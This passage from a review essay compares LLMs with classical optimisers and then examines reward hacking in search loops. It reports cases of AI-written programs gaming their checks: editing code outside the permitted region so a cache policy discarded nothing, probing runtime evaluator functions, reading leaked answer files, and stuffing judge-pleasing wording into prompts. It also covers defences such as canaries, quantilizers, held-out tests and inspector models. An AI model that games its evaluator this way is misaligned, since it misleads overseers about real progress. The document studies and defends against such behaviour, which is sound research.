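In five dimensions, a ball of volume 8π²r⁵/15 replaces the circle. On the physical systems, the plain LLM covered 22% of the space on average, CMA-ES 71% and the tree search 96%. The tree search used so many trials exploring that it had few left to refine what it found. Redko and colleagues attribute this partly to how they configured it.

Coverage is a crude measure. One distant trial enlarges the circle even if the space inside is almost empty, and by this formula four trials at the corners of a square would cover 157% of it. Coverage also exaggerates differences in five dimensions, where the LLM's 20% and CMA-ES's 41% correspond to radii of about 0.52 and 0.60 in a cube of side 1.

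A second measure supports the same conclusion more directly. It divides the distance between the first and last trial by the total length of the path, so a straight line scores 1 and a random walk of 50 trials about 0.14. The plain LLM mostly kept going in one direction, averaging between 0.53 and 0.68 on the four sets of problems, while CMA-ES averaged between 0.11 and 0.18.

The invented functions suit this behaviour because each score is the absolute value of a formula in x and y. Where the formula changes sign, a whole curve of points scores a perfect zero. In the physical problems, the search has to recover two hidden numbers, such as the strength and frequency of an oscillation, using the distance between a predicted curve and the true one. A predicted curve with the wrong frequency can match part of the true curve fairly well, which creates local optima where a greedy search can get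 stuck.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. One of the five physical systems is a spring with a linear response, so its error surface should be close to a smooth bowl, where greedy search ought to work, but the published results don't list the systems separately. On the physical problems, the LLM also reached its best score at trial 46 of 50 on average, which looks more like slow progress than a search stuck in a local optimum. More trials didn't close the gap, at least on the five-variable problems. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat CMA-ES on 12 of the 48 after 50 trials, but on only 5 after 100.

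None of the three models is a current frontier model. Hu and colleagues' results with Opus 5 suggest that a stronger model can do much better if it keeps its reasoning between steps.

Yitao Li (2026), in *Greedy Is a Strong Default*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict Redko and colleagues. Li used Claude Opus 4.6 as the proposer and compared rules for accepting its candidates. A greedy rule keeps a candidate only if the score improves. *Simulated annealing* also accepts a worse candidate with probability

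exp(change in score / T)

where T is a temperature that falls during the search. Early on, this lets the search leave a local optimum. On one task, tuning 12 settings of XGBoost (a popular method for tabular data), the greedy rule and simulated annealing scored 0.9314 and 0.9313 on average, but annealing used about 28 evaluations instead of 13. Running three agents in parallel with instructions to explore different regions didn't help either, and all the variants ended up with similar settings.

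Li's explanation is that an LLM proposes candidates from a small, conventional part of the search space. If that part contains only one local optimum, annealing has no other optimum there to move to. CMA-ES scored 0.9317 with an unusual combination of settings that none of Li's agents proposed, though it needed 50 evaluations.

Redko and colleagues use "greedy" to describe where the LLM looks for its next candidate, while Li uses it to describe which candidates the loop keeps. Opus 4.6's first proposal could change several settings at once and brought most of the total gain on every task. Such a jump depends on knowing what the settings mean, and that knowledge doesn't help when they are just called x and y.

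The evidence for Li's broader claims is thin because each method was run only three times. Li estimates that differences below about 0.005 can't be distinguished from noise. XGBoost's default settings already score 0.9292, so all results on the XGBoost task fall within this margin. On a breast-cancer task, the greedy rule's lead of 1.8 points over annealing amounts to about two of the 114 test cases. On an image task, the best of three LLM runs beat random search, but the three runs averaged slightly below it. The difference in failures on the image task is more convincing, since none of the LLM's roughly 25 evaluations ended in a useless model, whereas 60% of random search's trials and 33% of SMAC's did.

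### Choosing designs and writing programs

An LLM limited to fixed ranges can't use much of what it learned in training. In the original autoresearch set-up, it can change anything in the training code, including the network's architecture. Ferreira and colleagues tested this separately and found that the choice of model mattered much more in this set-up. The smallest version of Qwen3.5, with 0.8 billion parameters, had an average best score of 0.9910, no better than Karpathy's settings. The 27-billion-parameter version reached 0.9814, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.9826 and Claude Opus 4.6 0.9770.

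Ferreira and colleagues conclude that even Opus 4.6 falls short of TPE, which scored 0.9768. The difference is 0.0002, about a tenth of the standard deviation between runs for either method, so the two are better described as tied. Unlike the LLM, TPE could not change the architecture beyond the 14 settings, so a tie suggests that the LLM's extra freedom helped little on this task. Only training time counted towards the 24 hours, so the result leaves out the time the LLM spent writing its proposals.

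LLMs may be more useful for choosing between quite different designs. In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, Xiaoyi Li (2026) analysed 10,469 experiments on recognising collisions in dashcam videos, which two agents based on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran over 27 days. Each design combined a *backbone*, an existing network that extracts features from each video, with an *encoder* that models how these features change over time. The best results all came from designs using V-JEPA 2, a backbone trained on video, while most of the alternatives were trained on still images.

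In the experiments that Li analysed after fixing several bugs, the combination of backbone and encoder accounted for 94% of the variation in scores, and the other settings for 6%. But some combinations appeared far more often than others. With ten experiments from each, the share explained by the combination falls to 50%. The choice of design therefore mattered on this task, but neither figure measures how well the LLMs chose.

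To test whether they did, Li trained 172 randomly chosen configurations from scratch. After 50 experiments, the best random one had an average precision of 0.9648, compared with 0.9852 for the agents. The comparison favours the agents, because their 50 experiments were the first after the bug fixes, and by then they had already seen the results of more than 7,000 others, while the random configurations started without that history. The two figures also fit poorly with the study's headline result, because both are higher than the 0.9245 it gives as the best score of the whole campaign.

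Bugs silently misconfigured about 8,975 of the campaign's experiments. For example, the code ignored the agents' choice of loss function and averaged features over time even when the agents asked for something else. The agents kept drawing conclusions from these results until people found the errors, a weakness that a score alone can't reveal.

The strongest evidence for LLMs comes from operations research, the mathematics of planning things such as stock levels and queues. In *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, Baek (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol a single, untuned prompt with a complete mathematical description of the problem, plus a Python sandbox with a fixed compute budget. In one version of the test, the model solved one instance at a time. In the other, it was given only a description of the problem class and broad ranges for the parameters, and had to write a program to solve any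 instance within 30 seconds. Baek then ran that program on all the test instances.

In the inventory problems, a shop decides how much to order when deliveries take time to arrive. In the queueing problems, a controller decides which queue each server works on, and in the assortment problems, a seller chooses which products to offer, given a model of how customers choose. The table gives the programs' results. On each instance, Baek compared the program with whichever existing method did best, and counted the program as no worse if it came within 0.1%.

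| Problem | Best existing methods | Average gain | Instances where the program was no worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost sales, fixed delivery time | Exact solution or tuned rules | 1.27% | 18 of 19 |
| Lost sales, random delivery time | Tuned rule | 0.60% | 7 of 7 |
| Ordering from two suppliers | Exact solution | −0.03% | 5 of 6 |
| Distribution through several levels | Tuned simple rule | 11.21% | 2 of 2 |
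| Small queueing networks | Exact solution | 0.00% | 7 of 7 |
| Networks in which jobs return to the same servers | Reinforcement learning | 5.00% | 5 of 6 |
| Assortment | Specialised solvers and neural networks | 0.00% | 3,393 of 3,393 |

A gain of zero against an exact solution is the best possible result. The larger gains are harder to judge, because the 11% was measured on only two instances and against a simple rule. Baek took the existing methods for comparison from the papers that supplied the test instances, and this left out some good methods. The model's program for lost sales with a fixed delivery time resembles one of the omitted methods, which orders enough to bring the projected stock up to a target, but adds a term for the uncertainty of that stock. Baek found no major new principle in this program or in the closely studied program for queueing networks, and couldn't rule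 out that the model had seen the test problems in training.

The method also needs a well-defined class of problem. When Baek asked for one program to cover every type of queueing network, it did much worse than separate programs for each type. *FrontierOR*, a benchmark of 180 large optimisation tasks, was created because existing benchmarks use examples far smaller and simpler than real problems, which is another reason to generalise cautiously.

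Even so, the programs are a remarkable result for one prompt, and the ability to write them is recent. Baek tested four models released between November 2025 and July 2026 and found that the newer ones did much better, especially at writing programs for a whole class of problems. Earlier negative results on LLM-written algorithms may therefore be a poor guide to current models.

### Why writing an algorithm is different

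To choose the next number from a table of scores, an optimiser must keep track of what each score implies. Redko and colleagues compare how classical optimisers and LLMs do this. A classical optimiser stores what it has learned in its parameters θ, proposes a candidate x = q(θ), and uses the candidate's score y to update θ. An LLM proposes its next candidate as q(θ, c), where θ is the model's weights and c is the text in the prompt. Only c changes during the search.

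For the 13 numerical settings in the autoresearch study, CMA-ES uses 91 numbers just to describe the shape of its sampling distribution, and ordinary code updates them after each batch. An LLM has to work out the equivalent from a list of trials in its prompt, usually without storing the result for the next step. The LLM has knowledge that CMA-ES lacks, but this helps only if the prompt contains information to which it can be applied. In Yitao Li's XGBoost experiments, for example, a version that was given only past settings and scores never detected that one class was three times as common as the other, while agents that could read the detailed results adjusted for this imbalance.

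Writing an algorithm makes much better use of an LLM's knowledge than writing out each route itself, as GPT-4 had to do in OPRO. The model can start from rules that researchers have developed over decades, adapt them to the problem and leave the arithmetic to a program. GPT-5.6 Sol could write code to search for a solution and test it in the sandbox before answering. Baek's "single query" therefore includes some search, even though there was no loop around the model.

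But LLMs that write programs can still do poorly when the problem is unfamiliar. Redko and colleagues asked LLMs to write *kernels*, small programs that carry out one operation on a graphics chip, and to improve them using error messages and measured speeds. In CUDA, a common language for such programs, feedback generally helped. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's share of correct kernels on one set of harder tasks rose from 43% to 73% over five rounds. In TVM IR, a much rarer language, it fell from 44% to 35%. MetaSchedule, a classical tuner, performed about as well as the LLMs on inputs of standard sizes but was faster on 65% to 71% of kernels when the inputs were unusually small.

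The models seemed to reuse familiar values regardless of the input. In matrix multiplication, three choices accounted for up to 78% of the kernels, and such generic choices could make a kernel up to 1.76 times slower than the best one for the same matrix size. The researchers also set the tasks differently in the two languages, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole gap.

The LLM had no tools in the tests within fixed ranges either. A current agent with a sandbox could run TPE on the 14 autoresearch settings, and it would be hard to say whether the LLM or the classical optimiser had won.

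### Hybrids

Centaur combines CMA-ES and an LLM in one search. CMA-ES proposes a candidate on every trial. On a random 30% of trials, the LLM receives this proposal, the centre, width and shape of the distribution CMA-ES samples from, the five best candidates and the last 20 trials. The LLM can replace the proposal, and almost always does. CMA-ES learns from every result, including those of the LLM's candidates.

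In one example, CMA-ES proposed processing 61 sequences at a time, and the LLM changed this to 64, a power of two that suits the hardware better. It also replaced the attention pattern with one that uses less memory. The new candidate scored better than any earlier one in that run.

Centaur averaged 0.9739 with Opus 4.6, the best result in the autoresearch study, while CMA-ES alone scored 0.9785. The versions of Centaur with Qwen3.5 scored 0.9763 and 0.9766, too close to TPE's 0.9768 to support Ferreira and colleagues' claim that even the smallest model is enough to beat every classical method. The researchers also varied how often the LLM took a turn.

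| Share of trials given to the LLM | Qwen3.5 0.8B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9744 | 0.9758 |
| 20% | 0.9748 | 0.9748 |
| 30% | 0.9766 | 0.9763 |
| 50% | 0.9768 | 0.9746 |
| 80% | 0.9849 | 0.9902 |

The hybrid beat CMA-ES alone when the LLM had at most half the trials, and did much worse when it had 80%. Most of these figures are averages of only two runs, so the differences among the smaller shares mean little.

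It is less clear that the LLM's knowledge explains the gain. In the run that Ferreira and colleagues examined closely, 6 of the LLM's 88 trials set a new best score, compared with 18 of the other 187, so its proposals succeeded slightly less often than those of CMA-ES. The 0.8-billion-parameter model, with 10% of the trials, also came close to Opus 4.6. An occasional jump away from the cloud might help CMA-ES whatever its source, and the experiment had no control that replaced the LLM's changes with random ones. Redko and colleagues' results offer some independent support for the hybrid, since the plain LLM won less often against Centaur than against CMA-ES on all four sets of problems.

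Ferreira and colleagues mention other hybrids that divide the work differently. SLLMBO combines proposals from an LLM and TPE, while LLaMA-ES uses an LLM to choose the settings of CMA-ES. LLAMBO uses the LLM to predict scores, a task for which LLMs seem poorly suited. LLAMBO's results on autoresearch were weak, and a 2025 reproducibility study cited by Rodrigues and colleagues found the LLM's predictions less useful than those of a Gaussian process or SMAC.

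The dashcam campaign used a simpler division of work that suits the strengths of both methods. The LLMs proposed designs, and a program then systematically varied the settings of the promising ones. These sweeps made up 7.6% of all experiments but 13% of the best hundred, while four of the best five came directly from the LLMs. An LLM could also supply just the first candidate, and a classical optimiser could continue from there without further calls to the model. In Rodrigues and colleagues' tests, Sonnet 4.6's first proposal raised accuracy from the default's 88.7% to 89.6%.

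## When a higher score is not a better solution

Every search method treats the score as if it were the objective. If the two differ, a more powerful search can give a worse result, because it is better at finding candidates that the evaluator overrates. Raising the score by exploiting a fault in the evaluator, without making progress on the objective, is called *reward hacking*.

### The gap between score and objective

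Let S(x) be the score of a candidate x, and V(x) its true value, meaning how well it serves the objective, on the same scale. A search method returns some candidates more often than others, and π stands for this distribution. Wahi defines the gap as the average score minus the average true value of the candidates in π:

gap(π) = E[S(x)] − E[V(x)]

A positive gap means the results look better than they are. Some papers, such as *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), subtract the other way round, so a positive gap in them means the score is too low.

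A gap between score and V can be harmless. For example, an evaluator that adds 0.2 to every score still ranks all candidates correctly. The gap becomes a problem when it grows as the search moves towards higher scores, which can be checked by comparing the gap for selected candidates with the gap for the model's unselected proposals. Measuring either gap requires an independent estimate of V, such as expert ratings or a separate set of tests.

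Part of the difference between S and V can be random error, which changes when the evaluator scores the same candidate again. Picking the highest of many noisy scores favours lucky candidates, as in the example of the 50 scaffolds. Scoring the finalists on fresh data corrects for this.

An evaluator that omits a requirement gives equal scores to candidates that differ in something the user cares about. Wang and colleagues give the example of a valid proof and a fabricated argument that receive the same score. Rescoring the candidates doesn't help, because the mistake is the same every time.

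A faulty evaluator can also give some candidates the wrong score. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a loop meant to improve an LLM judge of software quality. A second LLM rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, closer to a set of reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose without any ratings, and the program that read its output silently filled in a 3 for every rating. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the judge's scattered 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop accepted the broken prompt.

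### How selection alone favours exploits

Wahi also shows, with a small exact example, how best-of-n sampling finds such faults. A model can produce five outputs:

| Output | Probability | True value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The evaluator is nearly right about the three common outputs and badly wrong about the two rare ones. If F(x) is the probability that one draw scores no higher than x, then best-of-n returns x with probability F(x)ⁿ minus the same power for the next-lower output. This gives the following averages:

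| Draws | Average score | Average true value | Chance of returning e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.309 | 0.5% |
| 8 | 0.776 | 0.680 | 3.9% |
| 32 | 0.899 | 0.491 | 14.8% |
| 100 | 0.950 | 0.290 | 39.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.102 | 99.3% |

With a single draw, the average score and the average true value almost agree, so testing the evaluator on typical outputs would reveal few problems. Up to eight draws, selection improves the true value. At 100 draws, the true value is lower than with no selection, although the average score has more than tripled. The model in this example is a fixed list of probabilities with no intentions. The exploit is selected because the rule keeps the highest score.

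The damage can start much sooner if the fault affects a common output. Wahi's second scoring rule gives 0.90, its highest score, to the worthless output a. Two draws are then enough to lower the average true value from 0.309 to 0.179.

A larger search is more likely to find rare exploits. By the formula for random search, an exploit with a probability of 0.001 per draw has a 63% chance of appearing in 1,000 draws and a 99.3% chance in 5,000, about as many candidates as Bérczi's typical AlphaEvolve run produced. FunSearch used a million samples, which would give even a one-in-a-million exploit a 63% chance of appearing. Someone who checks 200 ordinary outputs by hand has only an 18% chance of seeing an exploit with a probability of 0.001.

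### Limits for best-of-n and quantilizers

Best-of-n can return only outputs it has drawn. The chance of drawing a particular output at least once in n attempts is at most n times its chance in one attempt, so best-of-n can make no output more than n times as likely. Output e has a 0.5% chance of being drawn in one attempt, so the bound for 100 attempts is 50%, while its actual chance of being drawn at least once is 39.4%.

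The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how much the whole distribution changes. It is the average, over the returned outputs, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Wahi cites a proof that the divergence for best-of-n is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 100, this is 4.6 − 0.99, or 3.6 nats.

The divergence in turn limits how much the gap can grow. If the error S − V always lies in an interval of width M, the gap changes by at most M√(KL/2). This bound gives little protection, because the gap can't change by more than M anyway, and the formula gives a smaller number only if the divergence is below 2 nats. The best-of-n bound guarantees this only for 19 draws or fewer.

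The AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed setting the limit directly. Her *quantilizer* ranks outputs by score, then picks at random from the top fraction q of the original distribution instead of taking the best. No output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was originally, so a quantilizer with q = 1% has the same 100-fold limit as best-of-100.

A quantilizer picks at random from a fixed top fraction of candidates, so the cap on its chance of returning an exploit doesn't rise with the number of draws. Suppose each draw has a 0.001 probability of being an exploit that outscores every honest candidate. Picking the best of 1,000 draws returns an exploit 63% of the time, while picking at random from the ten best returns one at most 10% of the time.

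Two methods with the same cap can produce results of different quality. In Wahi's first example, a quantilizer with q = 1/8 has an average true value of 0.728, better than the 0.680 of best-of-8. With q = 1%, it averages 0.25, worse than the 0.290 of best-of-100. The safety of both methods also depends on the model's original proposals. If an exploit already makes up 5% of them, a cap of 100 offers no protection. A random choice among the ten best proposals is of little use to a mathematician looking for a record packing.

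The simplest way to limit search is to draw fewer candidates, but it is hard to know how many to draw. Eight draws are best under Wahi's first scoring rule and one is best under the second, even though the average score rises with every additional draw under both. Finding the best number therefore requires an independent measure of the true value.

### Why these limits fail in a search loop

Best-of-n draws every sample from the same distribution, whereas a search loop adds earlier winners to the prompt for later calls. In both cases, the chance that at least one call produces an exploit is at most the sum of the chances for the individual calls, but in a search loop each call's chance depends on what has been added to its prompt.

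Suppose a model finds an exploit with probability 0.001 when its prompt contains only honest programs, and copies the exploit half the time once the prompt includes it. After the first discovery, the next copy takes two calls on average instead of a thousand. The caps for best-of-n and quantilizers don't cover this, because they are relative to what the model proposed before it saw any winners.

A loop can also build an exploit in stages. If an exploit needs three changes and each raises the score, keeping partial progress saves as many attempts as it did for the program that needed three ideas.

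*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which an exploit displaced real progress. An LLM reading a prompt stores intermediate results for every token in its *KV cache* (key-value cache), which can take up as much memory as the model's weights. The researchers used OpenEvolve to search for a policy that discards most of this cache but still lets the LLM answer questions about the prompt.

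Two of four runs produced policies that scored 95.6 on a test of long prompts with 88% of the cache supposedly discarded, almost the same as the 95.7 for the full cache. Poudel and colleagues found this suspicious and checked which tokens the policies kept. Both kept all of them. The original code put the k most important tokens last, then returned the last k. The LLM had removed the five characters that select the last k, so the function returned every token, and the evaluator didn't check how many it received. With the line repaired, the policies scored 68.2 and 27.0, while the project's best policy scored 84.6.

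The same fault determined the result of a later run of 1,500 iterations. At iteration 1073, the best program scored 90.7 by combining the same three signals as the project's best policy. By iteration 1264, a program that discarded nothing had replaced it, scoring 95.6, and the search didn't keep the earlier program, which hadn't exploited the fault. The edited line was outside the part of the program that the LLM was supposed to change. Comments in the code marked that part, but OpenEvolve didn't mention the markers in its prompt or enforce them.

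The LLM in the later run was a small Qwen3.5 model with its reasoning mode off, and the deletion looks like an ordinary coding mistake. A limit on edit size would not have prevented it.

### Stricter evaluators

Evaluators for mathematical problems can be very strict, but they still have to check the right condition. Georgiev and colleagues observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited the way they had set up a problem instead of solving it. One cause was that the evaluator checked a condition, such as a function being positive, only at separate points when it had to hold everywhere.

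Suppose the evaluator checks that a function is positive by testing it at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function cos(20πx) passes because it equals 1 at all of these points, even though it equals −1 halfway between them. Halving the spacing exposes it, but cos(40πx) passes the new test. A finer grid makes such exploits harder to find but still possible, while a proof that the function is positive everywhere rules them out. Using cheap LLMs as part of the evaluation also led to exploits, because their answers were unreliable.

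The evaluator for the cache policies now checks at every stage that a policy returns the permitted number of tokens, and rejects violations as invalid instead of giving them a low score. This closes one loophole completely. Poudel and colleagues also recommend rejecting any edit outside the marked part of the program, which would protect code that nobody thought to test.

Some exploits use code outside the candidate program. In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026), programs written by Gemini 3.5 Flash were supposed to plan data transfers between clouds using the information provided. One instead searched the functions running at the time for names such as "sim", "eval" and "runner". It tried to use these functions to score several plans and submit the best.

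The researchers removed such programs by discarding every score above 0.015, since legitimate programs reached only about 0.01. A cap like this is easy to apply, but it misses exploits that score below it and would discard a legitimate solution that scored above it. Running the candidate in a separate process without access to the evaluator's functions would block this kind of exploit whatever the score.

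Wahi gives some evidence of how often fixed checks are useful. In about 50 rounds of prompt optimisation on ten sets of test cases, automatic checks rejected or reversed 13 changes. Three of these told the model to read files or run commands, and six had lowered the pass rate. The total of 13 overstates the checks' usefulness a little. It includes the placeholder prompt, which Wahi writes elsewhere was accepted by the automatic selection and caught only by a person. It also includes two changes that broke a limit on added examples that was stricter than the one in the optimiser's own instructions.

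Fixed checks catch only the problems someone listed in advance. Wahi's scan for forbidden instructions searches for known phrases, so it misses instructions that have the same effect but different wording.

### When the evaluator is a language model

If an LLM judge's scores depend on wording, an optimiser can raise them by changing the wording alone. In one of Wahi's loops, an LLM reviewed contracts and explained each problem it found, and an LLM judge compared these explanations with those of human reviewers. The optimiser rewrote the reviewing prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of the judge's preferred terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying problems did not change.

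Wahi doesn't say how many cases these percentages cover. The two rates probably cover different numbers of explanations, because among test sets of up to 100 cases, only a set of 65 could produce both figures, and the compliance sets Wahi lists are much smaller. The change is still large, and the separate precision figure shows what kind of change it was.

Wrong reference answers can do more damage than a judge that is easily fooled. In another loop, a data-loading error marked a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The system correctly reported the omission, but the judge counted this as a false alarm, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the prompt. Unlike the change in wording, this edit made the system worse at checking contracts.

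Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, gave an early demonstration that repeated revision can raise a judge's score without a matching rise in human ratings. They started with 23 college application essays written by people. In each of five rounds, one copy of an LLM judged the essay, giving advice and a score from 1 to 10 under a written rubric, and another copy revised it. Three human readers scored each essay under the same rubric, and no reader saw two versions from the same series of revisions.

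With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human readers' scores, which fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation were the only areas where both sets of scores kept improving. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were again too high, but the human scores rose in the later rounds.

The experiment had a useful control, a second judge that used the same model but was given each essay without the earlier conversation. Its scores stayed close to the human ones. Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and the first judge shared the same blind spots because they were the same model. But the second judge was also that model, and it did not overrate the revised essays.

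The conversation itself may have raised the scores, for example because the judge could see that the author had followed its advice. But this doesn't fully explain the result either, because the difference between the judge's scores and the human scores was no longer statistically significant when the judge and the author saw different amounts of the history, even if the judge saw more.

Both models are now far out of date. Wahi's cases show that prompt optimisers can still exploit judges from a model family released in 2026, but the optimisers revised a reusable prompt rather than a single essay, so the cases can't show whether current models would repeat the essay result.

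The essay experiment suggests a simple defence, which is to have a judge that can't see the conversation history score each version. Rewriting the rubric is less promising. Wahi made the code judge's rubric stricter over four rounds, but its agreement with the reference ratings did not improve. Telling the judge to write its reasons before its score then raised exact agreement from 23 of 54 repositories (42.6%) to 28 (51.9%), in single runs. This improvement is uncertain because the original rubric had already matched on 25, and a model had supplied most of the reference ratings.

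### Held-out data and independent measures

Testing on new cases protects against a prompt that is overfitted to the old ones. On Wahi's largest set, optimisation raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 cases available to the optimiser and by 10.5 points on 19 that were held back. The second gain is only two cases, so the result is encouraging at best, though Wahi regards it as good evidence that the improvement generalises.

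Testing on new cases doesn't help if the evaluator has the same fault on all of them. A preamble full of favoured terms would get a high score from the same judge on any contract. Poudel and colleagues' evaluator had a second stage with held-out questions, and the cache policy that discarded nothing scored 95.6 there too. Detecting these exploits required a different measure, which was precision for the contract prompt and the number of tokens kept for the cache policy.

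A held-out set also becomes less independent with use. Even if the optimiser never sees the cases, a person who repeatedly stops or restarts runs based on their held-out scores is selecting for solutions that do well on those cases. Wahi therefore also recommends a final, unused set.

A test case with a wrong expected answer can reveal cheating. In one set of 47 contract cases, the answer key mistakenly called a full stop in a standard preamble a serious violation. No honest reviewer would flag this, yet some runs passed all 47 cases because the agents had found files containing the expected answers. Without access to those files, the same system passed 68.1% of the cases.

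Wahi now adds impossible cases, called *canaries*, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. A canary can reveal a leaked answer key, but it would not have caught the contract prompt, which scored well with the judge without access to any answers. A system could also fail the canary and still cheat on all the other cases.

### Inspecting candidates with a second model

A second LLM can read a candidate's code and look for exploits that no fixed rule covers. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) tested this on the 26 circles with a system called Vesper. Its proposers are coding agents, LLMs that can read files and run code before they submit a program. After the evaluator scores a program, another agent inspects it and removes it from the pool of possible parents if it appears to exploit the evaluator.

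Each row in the table combines two runs with inspection and two without, all with the same token budget. In some runs, the proposers could also look up all earlier attempts.

| Proposer | Could look up attempts | Share flagged | Best valid score with inspection | Best valid score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
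| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

In the runs without inspection, the larger model's highest raw scores exceeded ten billion. A simple upper limit on the score would have ruled these out, since the area argument shows that the radii can't add up to more than 2.877. Before reporting the best valid scores, Ishibashi and colleagues excluded every score above 3 from these runs.

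The paper states that inspection improved the larger model's search, but its table shows no such gain. The best valid score with inspection was the same as without it in one comparison and lower in the other three. Inspection also uses tokens. When the larger model could not look up earlier attempts, it produced 338 programs per run with inspection and 452 without. With only two runs per setting, these differences could be due to chance.

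The best scores may also reflect a subtler exploit. A sum of 2.63599 is slightly above the best known packing's 2.635983. Either Vesper improved the record by a few millionths, or its evaluator allowed tiny overlaps, as OpenEvolve's does. If it allowed overlaps, even the scores listed as valid contain a small exploit that neither the inspector nor the limit of 3 removed.

Ishibashi and colleagues don't report how often the inspector was wrong, so the shares it flagged are not exact rates of reward hacking. The inspector was GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini in every run, so when it checked the smaller model's programs, it had the same blind spots as the model that wrote them. It probably didn't miss any crude exploits in those programs, though, because the smaller model's raw scores stayed below 2.636 even without inspection.

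Ishibashi and colleagues conclude from these results that more capable models produce more exploits. This is plausible, since a better programmer can find more ways around an evaluator, but the evidence comes from only two models on one task. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in LLM evaluation, warns against inferring a general effect of scale from such comparisons and against combining different kinds of reward hacking into one rate. Collections of cases can't show how common reward hacking is either. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), for example, Dharna, Lu and colleagues present 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour in AI systems, which they chose for being surprising.

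A reviewer can't reliably predict a change's effect by reading it. An LLM reviewer had approved six of the 13 changes that Wahi's checks stopped. Testing showed that these six lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. When the reviewer rejects a change, the optimiser can revise it up to three times, with access to the earlier objections. Wahi acknowledges that a change accepted on the third attempt may be better, or may only be better suited to this reviewer.

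## Whether the model pursues the objective it is given

Best-of-n sampling can find an exploit even if the model is only a fixed probability distribution over outputs. An LLM also receives instructions, often receives its earlier scores and may be able to run code, so it could look for an exploit itself. To tell whether it does, it helps to distinguish between what the user wants, what the prompt states, what the evaluator scores and what the model tends to produce because of its training.

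Suppose a company wants a faster program for sorting its customer records, and the program must also be correct and careful with personal data. The prompt mentions only speed and correct output. The evaluator runs each program on 20 files, checks the output against the right answers and measures the time. The model writes some kinds of program more often than others because of the code and rewards it learned from. If the winning program leaks personal data, the cause could be the prompt, the evaluator or the model's tendencies, and often all three contribute.

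### Ties in the score

One argument implies that the model's tendencies matter even if the evaluator makes no mistakes. It has three premises:

1. Selection acts only on the score.
2. Many candidates have the same score but differ in ways that nobody scores.
3. Selection can't choose between such candidates, so the result depends on how often the model proposes each kind.

The proposer's tendencies therefore determine whatever the score leaves open, which is more for some problems than for others. If the score is pass or fail, every program that passes is tied. Even in circle packing, where the score has many decimal places, very different programs can output the same record packing.

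In the sorting example, suppose that two kinds of program take exactly two seconds. The tidy kind deletes its temporary file at the end, while the untidy kind leaves it in a shared folder, with customers' names in it. The evaluator never looks in that folder. The model writes a tidy fast program 4% of the time and an untidy one 1% of the time, and all its other programs are slower and leave nothing behind. If best-of-n sampling breaks ties at random, it gives these results:

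| Draws | Chance of finding a fast program | Chance that the result leaves the file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 8.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 19.9% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 20% |

Let a be the chance of a tidy fast program in one draw and b the chance of an untidy one. Once the search has found a fast program, the chance that it returns an untidy one is

b/(a + b)

which is 20% here. The number of draws doesn't appear in the formula. A model with the two probabilities swapped would leave the file 80% of the time and get exactly the same scores.

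A large enough search can remove the model's influence on the result, but only if the score separates the candidates and the model sometimes writes the highest-scoring one. If tidy programs were slightly faster, and the timing precise enough to show it, best-of-n would return one whenever it appeared. Even a model that rarely wrote them would almost certainly produce one in enough draws. But the score would then determine the result, which might not be the one the user would choose. Deleting a file takes time, so a search for speed is more likely to favour the untidy program. When the score doesn't separate the candidates, more search only reproduces the model's own proportions of tidy and untidy programs more reliably.

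In a loop, more search can increase the model's influence. Hill sampling, for example, also accepts a new program that scores the same as the current one, so it can move between tied programs. Suppose that the model makes one edit per round and that no edit changes the program's speed, and therefore its score. If 2% of edits to a tidy program make it untidy, and 0.5% of edits to an untidy program make it tidy, the long-run chance of an untidy program is 2/(2 + 0.5), or 80%. Starting from a tidy program, the chance is already 74% after 100 rounds.

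The argument shows that the model has influence, but not that it has a goal, since even a preference for short variable names can decide ties. The influence would be dangerous only if the model's tendencies leaned in the same harmful direction across many tasks without anyone noticing. Scoring tidiness would fix this example, but this kind of fix works only for properties that someone has thought to score.

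### What models do when they see a low score

When scores tie, the model's own tendencies can affect the result, but showing the model its scores also gives it a target. McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, tested this with OpenAI models of the time. In one task, a model could get a high reward only by editing a checklist so that it seemed to have finished research it hadn't done. After each low-scoring attempt, the model saw its reward and a request to reflect on how to improve.

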